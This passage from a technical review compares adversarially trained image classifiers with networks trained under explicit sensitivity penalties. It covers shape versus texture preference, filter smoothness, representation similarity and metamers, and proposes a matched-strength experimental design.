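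There are also reasons to doubt the null result. Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each kind of training, and they expected no change from adversarial training. A shift towards shape would have counted against the benchmark, so finding no shift is weak evidence that none occurs. They expected no change because adversarial perturbations leave shape and texture looking the same to people, but perturbations that people can't see change what networks learn in many other ways.

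The choice of classes also matters. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive classes, adversarial training was the only one of five kinds of training that changed the preference significantly (p = 0.006). They take this as a reason to avoid such classes, because even training designed to promote reliance on shape had no clear effect there. But a change in either direction means the null result doesn't hold for objects in general.

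A preference for coarse detail could reconcile much of the evidence. Repainting an image mostly replaces its fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail is left with the shape. Filled silhouettes and near-binary images also keep their coarse structure, but white contours on black lose it, because a thin line nearly disappears when the image is blurred. A network that depends on coarse structure would therefore gain nothing from the contours. Replacing the contours in the new benchmark with filled silhouettes of the same objects would test this explanation.

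### Do ordinary networks rely on texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that ordinary networks have the dependence on texture that adversarial training is usually said to correct. They point out that the cue-conflict images carry texture across the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture class. The textures also include colours and small shapes. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have influenced them to favour shape.

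In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) found that making the background texture less prominent increased shape preference in every network they tested.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

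| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3×3 | Shuffled, 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

Smoothing the texture reduces the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth, whereas shuffling small patches reduces it by almost three-quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. The comparison is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds block-like patterns that could confuse a network for other reasons. The patches may also be too small to show some textures.

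If they are right, adversarial training can't be correcting a strong dependence on texture, but it could still shift a network from local shape to larger structure. The shuffling results fit this idea. When Caltech-256 images were cut into four pieces and shuffled, the network trained at 8/255 misclassified over 40% of the images it had previously recognised, compared with 15% for the ordinary network. Cutting an image this way leaves most small parts intact, but it also creates long, sharp edges where the pieces meet, and an adversarially trained network might be especially sensitive to those.

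Burgert and colleagues included no adversarially trained networks in their main comparison, but Kim and colleagues ran a version of the test on theirs and found a significant difference from the ordinary network (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶). Three tests of shape and texture have therefore found two significant differences and one null result for the same kind of training, so whether adversarial training changes the preference depends on how that preference is defined.

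A network can depend on large structure without recognizing objects as people do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* compared an adversarially trained network with networks trained on images that imitate how human eyesight develops.

In that 2025 paper, the adversarially trained network had a lower shape preference than the others, well below the human range. Given images of whole scenes arranged into abstract shapes, it and an ordinary network grouped the images mainly by the kind of scene, while the other networks grouped them by shape.

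### Other ways to raise the score

Methods other than adversarial training also shift networks' answers towards shape on the cue-conflict test. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with simple alterations to the training images. The table lists shape and texture answers separately, each as a share of all test images.

| Training images | Shape preference | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
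|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| With blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| With random noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Blur, noise, colour changes, larger crops, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last network's score is close to the 70% of Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the network keeps much more of its ImageNet accuracy (71% compared with 58%). Its shape answers more than tripled, so its score did not rise only because it gave fewer texture answers. Noise and blur both make fine detail less reliable, which again suggests that a network's score will rise if it just stops depending on fine detail, without a worst-case search.

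Hermann and colleagues also showed that a network with a low score can still hold a good deal of information about shape that its decisions don't reflect. When they fitted linear classifiers to the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, the classifiers identified the shape of a cue-conflict image 66% of the time and the texture 81% of the time. Adversarial training might therefore raise the score partly by changing how the network weighs features it would have learned anyway.

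Adversarial training may increase reliance on shape even when it adds little robustness. Zhang and Zhu trained two networks on Tiny ImageNet with one-step attacks, and both kept almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255. On repainted images, the two networks reached 15% and 20% accuracy, compared with 7% for the ordinary network and 19% for one trained with PGD at 8/255. These results seem to conflict with the view that features change in step with robustness, although the two networks may have resisted smaller perturbations, which Zhang and Zhu did not test.

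### What explicit penalties might do

The closest evidence on explicit penalties concerns weight decay. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 16 broad ImageNet classes with many combinations of weight decay and learning rate. Networks trained with higher values of both gave more shape answers and had a higher shape preference. They suspect that a high learning rate acts like noise in the training images. Because the two settings interact, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. Weight decay gave ResNets no adversarial robustness in Lunk and colleagues' tests.

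*How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) added another kind of penalty, a consistency loss, which grows when a network gives different predictions for differently altered copies of the same image. This greatly raised the shape preference of a small vision transformer and tended to raise that of a ResNet-50. Like an input-gradient penalty, the loss penalises sensitivity to changes in the image, but these changes are large and visible instead of tiny changes in pixel values.

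Input-gradient penalties might well have a similar effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained one Swin transformer on ImageNet with a gradient penalty and another adversarially, and the penalised network's gradients followed the edges in an image as closely as the other's. Gradients show where a network is sensitive, but they don't show whether it would classify an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture as a cat or an elephant. It is harder to predict whether Lipschitz-constrained networks would rely on shape, because orthogonal layers preserve fine detail.

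Testing the Swin transformers would take little computation, since the models are public and the cue-conflict set has only 1,280 images. The baseline would have to be the ordinary Swin, because shape preference varies between architectures. Counting shape and texture answers separately would show whether any rise in the ratio came from better use of shape. Adding filtered images and filled silhouettes would show whether coarse detail was enough to explain the rise.

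## What changes inside the network?

Tests of transfer and shape measure what a network can do with its features. Researchers have also inspected networks directly by examining their filters, single units, whole layers, and the images they treat as equivalent. Adversarial training changes all of these, but almost none of the studies include a network trained with an explicit penalty on sensitivity.

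### Smoother filters

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Chen and colleagues measured the roughness of these filters by their total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. They used the same three pairs of networks as in their shape tests. They also added random noise to images that both networks in a pair had labelled correctly.

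| Network | Total variation, ordinary | Total variation, adversarial | Accuracy with noise, ordinary | Accuracy with noise, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.2 | 63.6 | 10.8% | 56.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.5 | 22.8 | 56.4% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 20.0 | 45.7% | 33.6% |

Adversarial training made the filters of AlexNet and GoogLeNet much smoother. In the ResNet-50, the filters became slightly rougher on average, although those in the first layer became smoother.

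Chen and colleagues propose that smooth filters make a network robust by blocking pixel-level noise. AlexNet's results fit this account. Noise made the first layer's output rougher in the ordinary network but hardly affected it in the adversarially trained network, which was five times as accurate on noisy images. But GoogLeNet's accuracy on noisy images halved, even though its filters became smoother by a similar proportion. ResNet-50 was the most robust of the three under attack, at 36%, so a network can become robust without its filters becoming smoother throughout.

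Total variation also falls whenever weights shrink, so weight decay could lower it without changing the pattern in any filter. Chen and colleagues did not vary weight decay or test a sensitivity penalty.

### More texture detectors in networks that prefer shape

Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection to find out what individual units respond to. This method compares the image regions where a unit is active with regions that people have labeled with about 1,400 concepts, such as "dog", "striped" or "red". Each unit is named after the concept it matches best.

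In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, and reduced the number of object detectors by 20% and object-part detectors by 26%. AlexNet changed in the same direction, with 117% more colour detectors, 7% more texture detectors and 28% fewer object detectors. It lost 30 dog detectors and gained 40 sky detectors. Its units also became more selective, responding to an average of about 22 concepts each instead of 26.

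The labels partly explain why networks with more texture detectors can still prefer shape on the cue-conflict test. The list of concepts includes stripes and spirals as textures, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes. A unit that helps to trace an outline may therefore get a texture label. For example, one "spiralled" unit in the ordinary AlexNet responds to clocks and car wheels. Switching it off changed 18 decisions that had followed shape and 22 that had followed texture.

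Chen and colleagues repeated this test for every unit. On average, switching off a texture unit changed almost twice as many texture decisions as shape decisions in the ordinary AlexNet, but about equal numbers of each in the adversarially trained one. They conclude that units in adversarially trained networks detect simple patterns useful for both kinds of decision.

However, these are counts, and the adversarially trained network makes nearly twice as many shape decisions as texture decisions. Its texture units affect nearly twice as large a share of its texture decisions as of its shape decisions. The experiment shows that texture units contribute to recognising shape, but not that adversarial training made them more specialised for it.

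The shift towards simple detectors can also occur without attacks. Chen and colleagues examined the shape-biased ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on repainted photographs. It too had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than an ordinary ResNet-50. Further training on ordinary photographs reversed the shift in texture, object and part detectors, and the network again relied more on texture than on shape. Any training that makes surface detail unreliable might therefore cause the shift, and a penalty on sensitivity to fine detail is a natural candidate for doing so.

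### Comparing whole layers

Individual units are hard to compare across networks, because two networks can encode the same information in different units. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids this problem by comparing how two layers arrange the same set of images. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with one row per image and one column per unit, and shift each column to have mean zero. Then

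CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling either representation does not change it.

Suppose the images are a dark dog, a light dog, a dark truck and a light truck. Layer X has one unit, which gives +1 for dogs and −1 for trucks. If layer Y has the same unit plus a second one that gives +1 for dark images and −1 for light ones, the CKA between X and Y is 0.71. If Y has only the brightness unit, the CKA is 0.

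In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA to compare the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. In an ordinary network the layers form blocks, with high similarity within each block and low similarity between blocks. Adversarial training at the standard radius removed the blocks almost entirely, so that even distant layers resembled each other. Making the network ten times wider hardly changed this. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same design had little similarity to each other.

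One study compared each layer's response to clean and attacked images. In ordinary networks, the two responses barely differed in up to the first third of the layers, but their similarity fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, similarity stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. Any network with low sensitivity near the data, including one trained with an explicit penalty, would probably show much the same pattern.

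The last layers also overfit most. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 98.2% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 44.2% on test images. As this overfitting developed, the later layers changed a great deal while the early ones stayed almost fixed.

Of the networks Cianfarani and colleagues studied, the closest to a penalised network was trained with TRADES, which adds to the clean loss a term for how far an attack can change the predictions. Its representations closely resembled those from PGD training, but TRADES, like PGD training, searches for attacks at every step.

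### Do robust networks become alike?

If robustness determines which features a network learns, robust networks with different designs should learn similar ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found evidence of this in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, after correcting for a weakness in the usual measures of similarity. Those measures can give a high score to two networks that rely on different features if the features usually occur together. For example, dog fur and dog ears nearly always appear together, so a network that relies on fur may arrange images in the same way as one that relies on ears.

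To separate features that usually occur together, such as fur and ears, researchers used representation inversion. They altered an unrelated image until one network represented it like a target image, then showed the result to a second network. If the first network uses only fur, the altered image needs to contain only the target's fur, and a network that relies on ears will represent it differently from the target. Networks with different designs were much less similar by this test than earlier work had suggested, but their similarity increased with robustness. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) reports the same increase using a variant of the similarity measure CKA that picks up small-scale structure.

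Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets, using L2 radii up to 3. Similarity rose with the radius on every dataset when the images were altered, but with ordinary images it rose consistently only on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the only measure that rose significantly with ordinary images was the one based on whether each image keeps the same ten nearest neighbours.

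The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. Lower accuracy probably contributes, since two networks that misclassify an image can give different wrong answers. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of the radius-3 ImageNet networks with a newly trained linear classifier, most pairs agreed more than the original networks had, even though accuracy fell. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the final layer rather than the features it receives.

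These results suggest that adversarial training strongly constrains the features a network learns. They don't show whether robustness alone has this effect, because none of the networks became robust through a penalty. Earlier comparisons of penalised representations gave mixed results. Roth and colleagues' data-dependent penalty changed the last hidden layer much as adversarial training did, whereas the Parseval penalty produced a very different representation.

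### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Engstrom and colleagues judged from example pictures that matching an adversarially trained network's activations recovers a recognisable image. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made images called model metamers by adjusting random noise until a chosen layer responded almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 classes.

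Metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks mostly looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing when asked to identify them, although the networks labelled them correctly. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier to recognise in all five networks tested, but they were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Training with random changes of the same size as the attacks did not give the same benefit. Neither did training on repainted photographs, although it raises shape preference and produces simpler detectors, as adversarial training does.

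Smoothness explains only part of why adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. When Feather and colleagues forced the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet to be smooth, people recognised them more often, but less often than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often than those of ordinary networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that each ordinary network ignores differences in its own peculiar way, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. This fits the finding that robust networks become more alike.

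More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues infer that something in the training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes the metamers recognisable.

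That would count against the view that features follow from robustness, but the data have another possible explanation. Input gradients become readable at a radius of only 1/255, so a little robustness may produce most of the change in features. This would also produce a large gap between the two groups and a weak correlation within one of them.

Feather and colleagues' second argument is based on two versions of AlexNet. One filters out fine detail before reducing the image's resolution, and the other begins with a fixed imitation of the brain's first visual area and adds noise during training. They measured the two as equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers far more often. The second network's robustness is doubtful, however. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, excluded seven networks with the same kind of first stage because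 AutoAttack did not run properly on them, and they suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of such networks.

None of these metamer experiments tested a network trained with a sensitivity penalty. Testing one would help decide between the two readings, because its robustness would not come from the procedure that Feather and colleagues credit.

### Images that a network is sure about

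Metamers match a whole layer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead considers every image to which a network gives at least a 90% probability of belonging to a class. To sample this set, its authors start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class probability until it reaches 90%. They then estimate the number of dimensions by the participation ratio:

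(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

with one variance for each principal direction of the samples. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.6.

Natural images of one CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio of only about 10, out of a possible 3,072. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks. The paper argues that this drop involves more than ignoring particular features, because the whole set contracts.

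Lower sensitivity could reduce the estimate even if the features stayed the same. If a linear classifier has large weights, a small step from the noise is enough to reach 90%, so the samples keep the noise's variation in nearly every direction. Dividing all the weights by a constant doesn't change which features the classifier uses or their proportions. But reaching 90% then requires pushing many pixels to their limits, where they no longer vary between samples, so the participation ratio falls. An explicit penalty might well have the same effect.

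Another test checks whether the samples vary in the same directions as natural images. It compares the leading directions that explain 90% of the variance in natural images with an equal number of leading directions from the network's samples. The overlap is the average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. Ordinary networks scored about the same as random directions, and the most robust ones scored only slightly higher.

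### Readable gradients and unrecognisable samples

This near-chance overlap is compatible with gradients that trace objects, because the two tests examine different images. Researchers usually plot gradients at natural photographs, while the samples start from noise, far from any photograph. A network's gradients can trace objects near natural images even if the network is confidently wrong elsewhere. The 90% threshold is also well above the 60% to 70% probability that robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

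The tests also measure different properties. Most of the variance in natural images comes from broad patterns of light and dark, and sharp edges contribute little. A gradient that follows an object's outline could therefore overlap little with the directions in which natural images vary most.

Whether images generated from a robust network are recognisable seems to depend on both the starting point and the target. Santurkar and colleagues produced recognisable pictures by following a robust network's gradient from noise that already had the coarse statistics of the class. Feather and colleagues started from plain noise, but their metamers had to match the activations of a whole layer rather than just one class probability. In the 2026 study, a few samples from the most robust networks did look like dogs, horses or deer, and these came from the classes with the fewest dimensions.

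These differences make the results compatible, but they may not be the full explanation. A direct check would be to measure how much a robust network's gradients at natural photographs overlap with the same leading directions.

The study includes a network from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' work on gradient penalties in its ImageNet experiments, but does not specify whether that network was trained with the penalty or adversarially. These experiments cover the number of dimensions, the distance from noise and the appearance of the samples. The overlap test used only CIFAR-10 networks.

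## How to compare a penalty with adversarial training at equal strength

Adding a penalised network to these tests would be easier than comparing it fairly with an adversarially trained one. Changing the penalty's coefficient or the adversarial training radius alters accuracy, robustness and features together. If the penalised network had noisier gradients, the penalty might just be too weak. Researchers therefore have to choose what to hold equal, and that choice can determine the result.

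### What each match leaves out

The simplest choice is to take the penalty's coefficient from theory, but this doesn't guarantee equal strength. The first-order formula gives the gradient term a weight of ε, and the effect of that weight depends on how the pixel values are scaled and whether the penalty squares the norm. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list weights of 0.8 for the loss and 1.2 for the gradient term in their Swin transformers, but equal weights in their ResNet-50s.

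Roth and colleagues instead matched clean accuracy to within about two percentage points. This shows how much robustness each method gains for a similar loss of accuracy, and it revealed the weakness of the global spectral penalty. However, networks with equal clean accuracy can differ in robustness, which could explain a difference in their features. Matching clean accuracy is also of little use on an easy task. Johnson and Rim's four networks for handwritten digits all scored between 99.4% and 99.6% on clean images, with or without protection against attack.

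Matching robust accuracy at one radius avoids that problem but doesn't control for robustness at other radii. Finlay and Oberman's strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network was 4 points more accurate under attack at 2/255 than the network adversarially trained at 8/255, but 13 points less accurate at 8/255. At some radius in between, the two would have looked equally robust. The norm matters too. At a radius of 0.15, Johnson and Rim's penalty trailed 40-step adversarial training by 16 points under L2 attack and by 35 points under L∞ attack.

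Even attacks with the same norm and radius can differ in strength. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits and compared several one-step attacks. One attack moves every pixel by ε. Another scales the gradient so that its largest entry equals ε, and most pixels move less. Both stay within the same L∞ radius, but an ordinary network lost 23 points of accuracy under the first and 5.5 under the second.

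Ismalej and colleagues scored each network against the attack used in its training. The networks trained on the weaker attack looked the most robust, but attacks moved their last-hidden-layer activations further than those of the other adversarially trained networks. They conclude that defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and on the stability of their representations. Much of the reversal seems to come from testing the networks trained on the weaker attack against that easier attack. Under the stronger attack at the largest radius, they lost 72 points of accuracy, while the networks trained on that attack lost 33, so the latter then do better on both measures.

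Strength could also be matched by the average size of the input gradient. The two robust Swin transformers already match on this measure, with an average L2 norm of 0.31 each, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network, but their robust accuracy differs by 4.5 points. One reason may be that the norm varies more between images in the penalised network, with a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 0.44 in the adversarially trained one. In a publicly released Swin trained adversarially, the average L1 norm was 11 on images that withstood a PGD attack and 76 on images that did not. An average over both groups is a poor guide to the gradient at the vulnerable images, and it doesn't measure how fast the gradient grows as the input moves away from them.

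Matching Lipschitz constants is even less informative, because rescaling a trained network's scores changes the constant but not the predictions, as Chiron and colleagues point out. Even limiting the constant during training does not determine accuracy or robustness. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that networks with a constant of 1 can range from accurate but fragile to robust but inaccurate on CIFAR-10, depending on the loss parameters.

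Matching compute is useful for anyone choosing a method in practice. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training, plus two more for each attack step. Their penalty takes five passes, so its closest matches are one-step adversarial training, with four, and two-step, with six, rather than three-step, with eight. Just before one-step training collapsed, it was only 0.8 points less robust than the penalty under a ten-step attack. But matching compute does not show whether the networks are equally robust, and a count of passes leaves out the search for settings that work.

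### The Swin comparison under different matches

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' two penalty strengths on ImageNet make it possible to estimate the gap at equal clean accuracy.

| Comparison with adversarial training (77.2% clean, 56.1% robust) | Penalised, clean | Penalised, robust | Gap in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coefficient | 77.8% | 51.6% | 4.5 points |
| Equal clean accuracy, interpolated | 77.2% | 51.9% | 4.2 points |
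| Stronger penalty | 76.2% | 52.5% | 3.6 points |

The middle row is an estimate based on the assumption that results for intermediate penalties lie on a straight line between the two measured networks. The drop in clean accuracy from 77.78% to 77.20% is 37% of the full drop to 76.20%. The stronger penalty raised robust accuracy by 0.90 points, and 37% of that is 0.33, which gives an estimated robust accuracy of 51.9%.

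This is an interpolation, and no one has trained the network it describes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues produced the network with the stronger penalty by fine-tuning the first one for 30 more epochs, so some of its extra robustness may come from the longer training. They report its clean accuracy as 76.20% in one place and 76.28% in another, but the estimated gap is 4.2 points either way.

Matching the two networks on robust accuracy would require training a new one. No penalty coefficient in the sweep gave more than 52.5%, so a stronger penalty cannot close the gap. Researchers would instead have to weaken the adversarial training by reducing its radius until robust accuracy at 4/255 fell to about 52%. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy would probably rise, so the penalised network, which is now slightly better on clean images, might then look worse.

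The choice matters more on CIFAR-10, where the penalised network was 2.5 points less robust but 8 points more accurate on clean images. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, reducing the adversarial training radius from 8/255 to 2/255 raised clean accuracy by about 10 points and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 8. At that rate, an adversarially trained network with the same clean accuracy as the penalised one would have a robust accuracy of about 36%, and the penalised network, at 39.6%, would be the more robust of the two.

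That estimate uses a rate from a different network, so it is only rough. The adversarially trained network may also have been poorly tuned. Its clean accuracy was about 17 points lower than the larger network from Mądry and colleagues, and its robust accuracy was about 2 points lower. We could conclude little about adversarial training in general from beating a weak reference network.

### One coefficient, opposite verdicts

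Comparing the two methods at a single penalty coefficient can be misleading. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiments, the penalised network with ReLU activations was 24.8 points less robust than the adversarially trained one. With GELU and the same coefficient, the gap was only 2.6 points. The penalty could therefore seem to fail or to nearly work, depending on which activation was tested.

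The two GELU networks are within a point of each other on clean accuracy, but in the ReLU pair the penalised network reaches only 16.9%, 43 points below the other. A weaker penalty might have given that network much better clean and robust accuracy. A fair comparison of the activations would require sweeping the penalty coefficient for each and comparing the best results. Finlay and Oberman's results suggest that ReLU networks would still fall short.

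### Confounds and controls

Matching the strength does not remove the other differences between two training runs. The table lists the ones most likely to affect this comparison.

| Confound | Control |
|---|---|
| Activation function | Use the same smooth activation throughout, then repeat with ReLU |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Tune each method separately with the same number of trials |
| Pretraining | Start all networks from the same weights, then repeat from random weights |
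| Data augmentation | Use one recipe, including for the ordinary network |
| Number of seeds | Train several networks at every strength and report the variation |
| Attack strength | Run AutoAttack on every network, at several radii and in both norms |
| Picking the best of many networks | Give each method the same number of candidates, and choose and score them with separate seeds |

A fair comparison may require different training settings for the two methods. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took their Swin recipe from earlier work on adversarial training, but for the penalty they halved the learning rate and raised its starting value. Without such changes, the penalty might have failed for reasons unrelated to features. When Srinivas and colleagues increased already large penalties, they lowered the learning rate in proportion, so some of the change across their sweep could come from slower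 learning. Training a few networks at a fixed learning rate would show how much.

Augmentation can have a larger effect than the one under study. Kim and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained with eight newer recipes, none of them adversarial. Shape sensitivity rose from 0.56 with basic training to between 0.75 and 0.85, a bigger change than in any of their adversarially trained networks, while the cue-conflict score stayed near 20%. If a penalised network used a newer recipe and the adversarially trained network used an old one, the recipes alone might explain the difference in shape sensitivity.

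The number of seeds limits how small a gap a study can detect. Suppose robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With three runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±1.1 points. That is enough to confirm a gap of 4 points, but showing that two methods agree within half a point would take about ten runs each. Srinivas and colleagues used ten seeds on CIFAR-10. The Swin comparison gives only single accuracy figures, and the error bars in Roth and colleagues' plots reflect the choice of test images, not variation between training runs.

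Weak attacks are a particular problem for claims that two methods are equally robust, because an attack can fail on one network and not the other. Roth and colleagues' finding of equal robustness, for example, still needs testing with AutoAttack.

Comparing the best of many adversarially trained networks with one ordinary network also exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training. If twelve networks are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best will score about 0.8 points above the average by luck. Salman and colleagues addressed this in their transfer experiments by choosing the radius with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another. This only partly solves the problem, because choosing a radius for each dataset still gives adversarial training a setting that ordinary training lacks. If the seeds varied only the transfer step, the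 results would also still depend on luck in the original ImageNet training.

This choice may help explain why other transfer results are less favourable to adversarial training. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), which compares nine ways of training a ResNet-34, the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on 12 of 19 transfer tasks.

### A full design

A matched-strength study could use one architecture with smooth activations, such as a ResNet-50 with GELU, and proceed as follows:

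1. Train networks with an input-gradient penalty and with adversarial training, each at five or more strengths. The range should run from almost no effect to a clear loss of clean accuracy.
2. Measure clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at several radii, and plot one against the other for each method.
3. Pick pairs with equal robust accuracy at the standard radius, and check that they also agree at half and twice that radius. Pick other pairs with equal clean accuracy.
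4. Compare input gradients, transfer, shape preference and representations within each pair.

Comparing the whole curves in step 2 shows whether one method is better at every strength or only at some. Comparing pairs of networks matched on clean accuracy, and other pairs matched on robust accuracy, shows whether a difference in features depends on which accuracy is matched. For example, if penalised networks transfer worse than adversarially trained ones at equal clean accuracy but equally well at equal robust accuracy, their lower robustness probably explains the worse transfer.

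The comparison could also include networks trained on mixtures of the two methods. Roth and colleagues trained such a series, gradually shifting the weight from adversarial training to their spectral penalty, and found that the results supported the equivalence. Measuring features along the series would show whether they change as the attacks disappear from training.

Training time is an obstacle. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that one Swin run took roughly a week on eight V100 GPUs. Testing two methods at five strengths with three seeds each would require 30 runs, or about 30 weeks on the same hardware. It would be more practical to start with a ResNet-50, which they trained for half as many epochs.

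The feature tests should measure how strongly gradients correlate with image edges, taking the gradients at attacked images as well as clean ones. They should count shape and texture answers separately and include filled silhouettes. They should also report absolute transfer accuracy on both full-sized and shrunken images.

Where the penalty applies also matters for transfer. Xu and colleagues allowed or forced the last layer to have larger weights, which should leave the earlier layers with smaller ones. Relative transfer rose while robustness fell, with a correlation of about −0.9 between the two. A penalty on the features alone can therefore leave the whole network fragile, because a last layer with large weights amplifies small changes in the features. For a comparison with adversarial training, the penalty should act on the loss or the final scores.

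To compare representations, Klabunde and colleagues used three measures besides CKA. Procrustes rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining distance. The other two compare each image's nearest neighbours and the topology of the two representations. CKA alone would be a weak test. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that CKA was high for nearly all similarly trained CIFAR-10 networks, even when they differed in which changes to an image they ignored.

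A similarity score also needs a baseline. In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, networks adversarially trained at radii 3 and 5 resembled each other more than networks trained at radii 0.1 and 5. A penalised network might therefore differ from its adversarially trained partner only because the two are unequally robust. The best baseline is the similarity between two adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random seed. If the penalised network is as similar to its partner as those two are to each other, the measure cannot distinguish the representations the two methods produce.

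### What each result would mean

Suppose a penalised network and an adversarially trained one are equally robust at every radius, but the penalised one transfers worse, follows texture more often and cannot be inverted into recognisable images. That would favour the view that adversarial training selects features in a way that penalties do not. The evidence would be stronger if the difference persisted at every strength and with more than one penalty.

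If the networks matched on all these tests, training on attacked images would no longer seem necessary for these features. But this result alone would not show whether adversarial training is a local penalty on sensitivity or whether features follow from robustness in general, because under both views a penalised network should have the same features as an equally robust, adversarially trained one.

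To separate the two views, the study would need networks that became robust in some other way, such as through a Lipschitz constraint. Such networks require special layers, so the adversarially trained networks compared with them should use the same layers with a much looser limit. If features depended on robust accuracy and not on the method, that would favour the view that they follow from robustness. If the gradient penalty reproduced the features of adversarial training but an equally robust Lipschitz-constrained network did not, the local-penalty view would be more plausible, because the features would depend on which kind of sensitivity training limits.

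The results could also be mixed. A gradient penalty might reproduce the readable gradients, which it affects directly, but not the transfer or the shape preference. In that case, readable gradients would be poor evidence that two networks use the same features.

### What published work has covered

No published study appears to have carried out the full design. The table shows the closest work on each combination of penalty and test.

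| Test | Weight decay | Spectral penalty or Lipschitz limit | Input-gradient or Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Swept, no robustness found (Lunk and colleagues) | Limits swept against one adversarially trained network (Chiron and colleagues) | Both methods swept at small radii (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues); close pair at the standard radius (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) |
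| Input gradients | Sparsity only (Lunk and colleagues) | Readable, but not matched (Serrurier and colleagues) | Both methods swept (Srinivas and colleagues); close pair (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) |
| Transfer | Swept, not matched (Xu and colleagues) | None found | Swept, not matched (Xu and colleagues) |
| Shape preference | Varied along with the learning rate (Hermann and colleagues) | None found | None found |
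| Representations | None found | Number of dimensions (*Parseval Networks*) | Singular values, at similar clean accuracy (Roth and colleagues) |

Robustness and gradients are the best covered, but the comparisons are still limited. The two Swin networks match only approximately, and at only one strength. Srinivas and colleagues compared the shapes of their curves rather than networks with equal robust accuracy.

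For transfer, Xu and colleagues come closest to a comparison at equal strength. They plotted absolute transfer accuracy at each penalty strength beside that of an adversarially trained network, but they did not pair networks of equal robustness. Too strong a Jacobian penalty lowered transfer accuracy because it hurt accuracy on the original task. They could not apply the Jacobian penalty to a wider ResNet-50 because the penalty needed too much memory.

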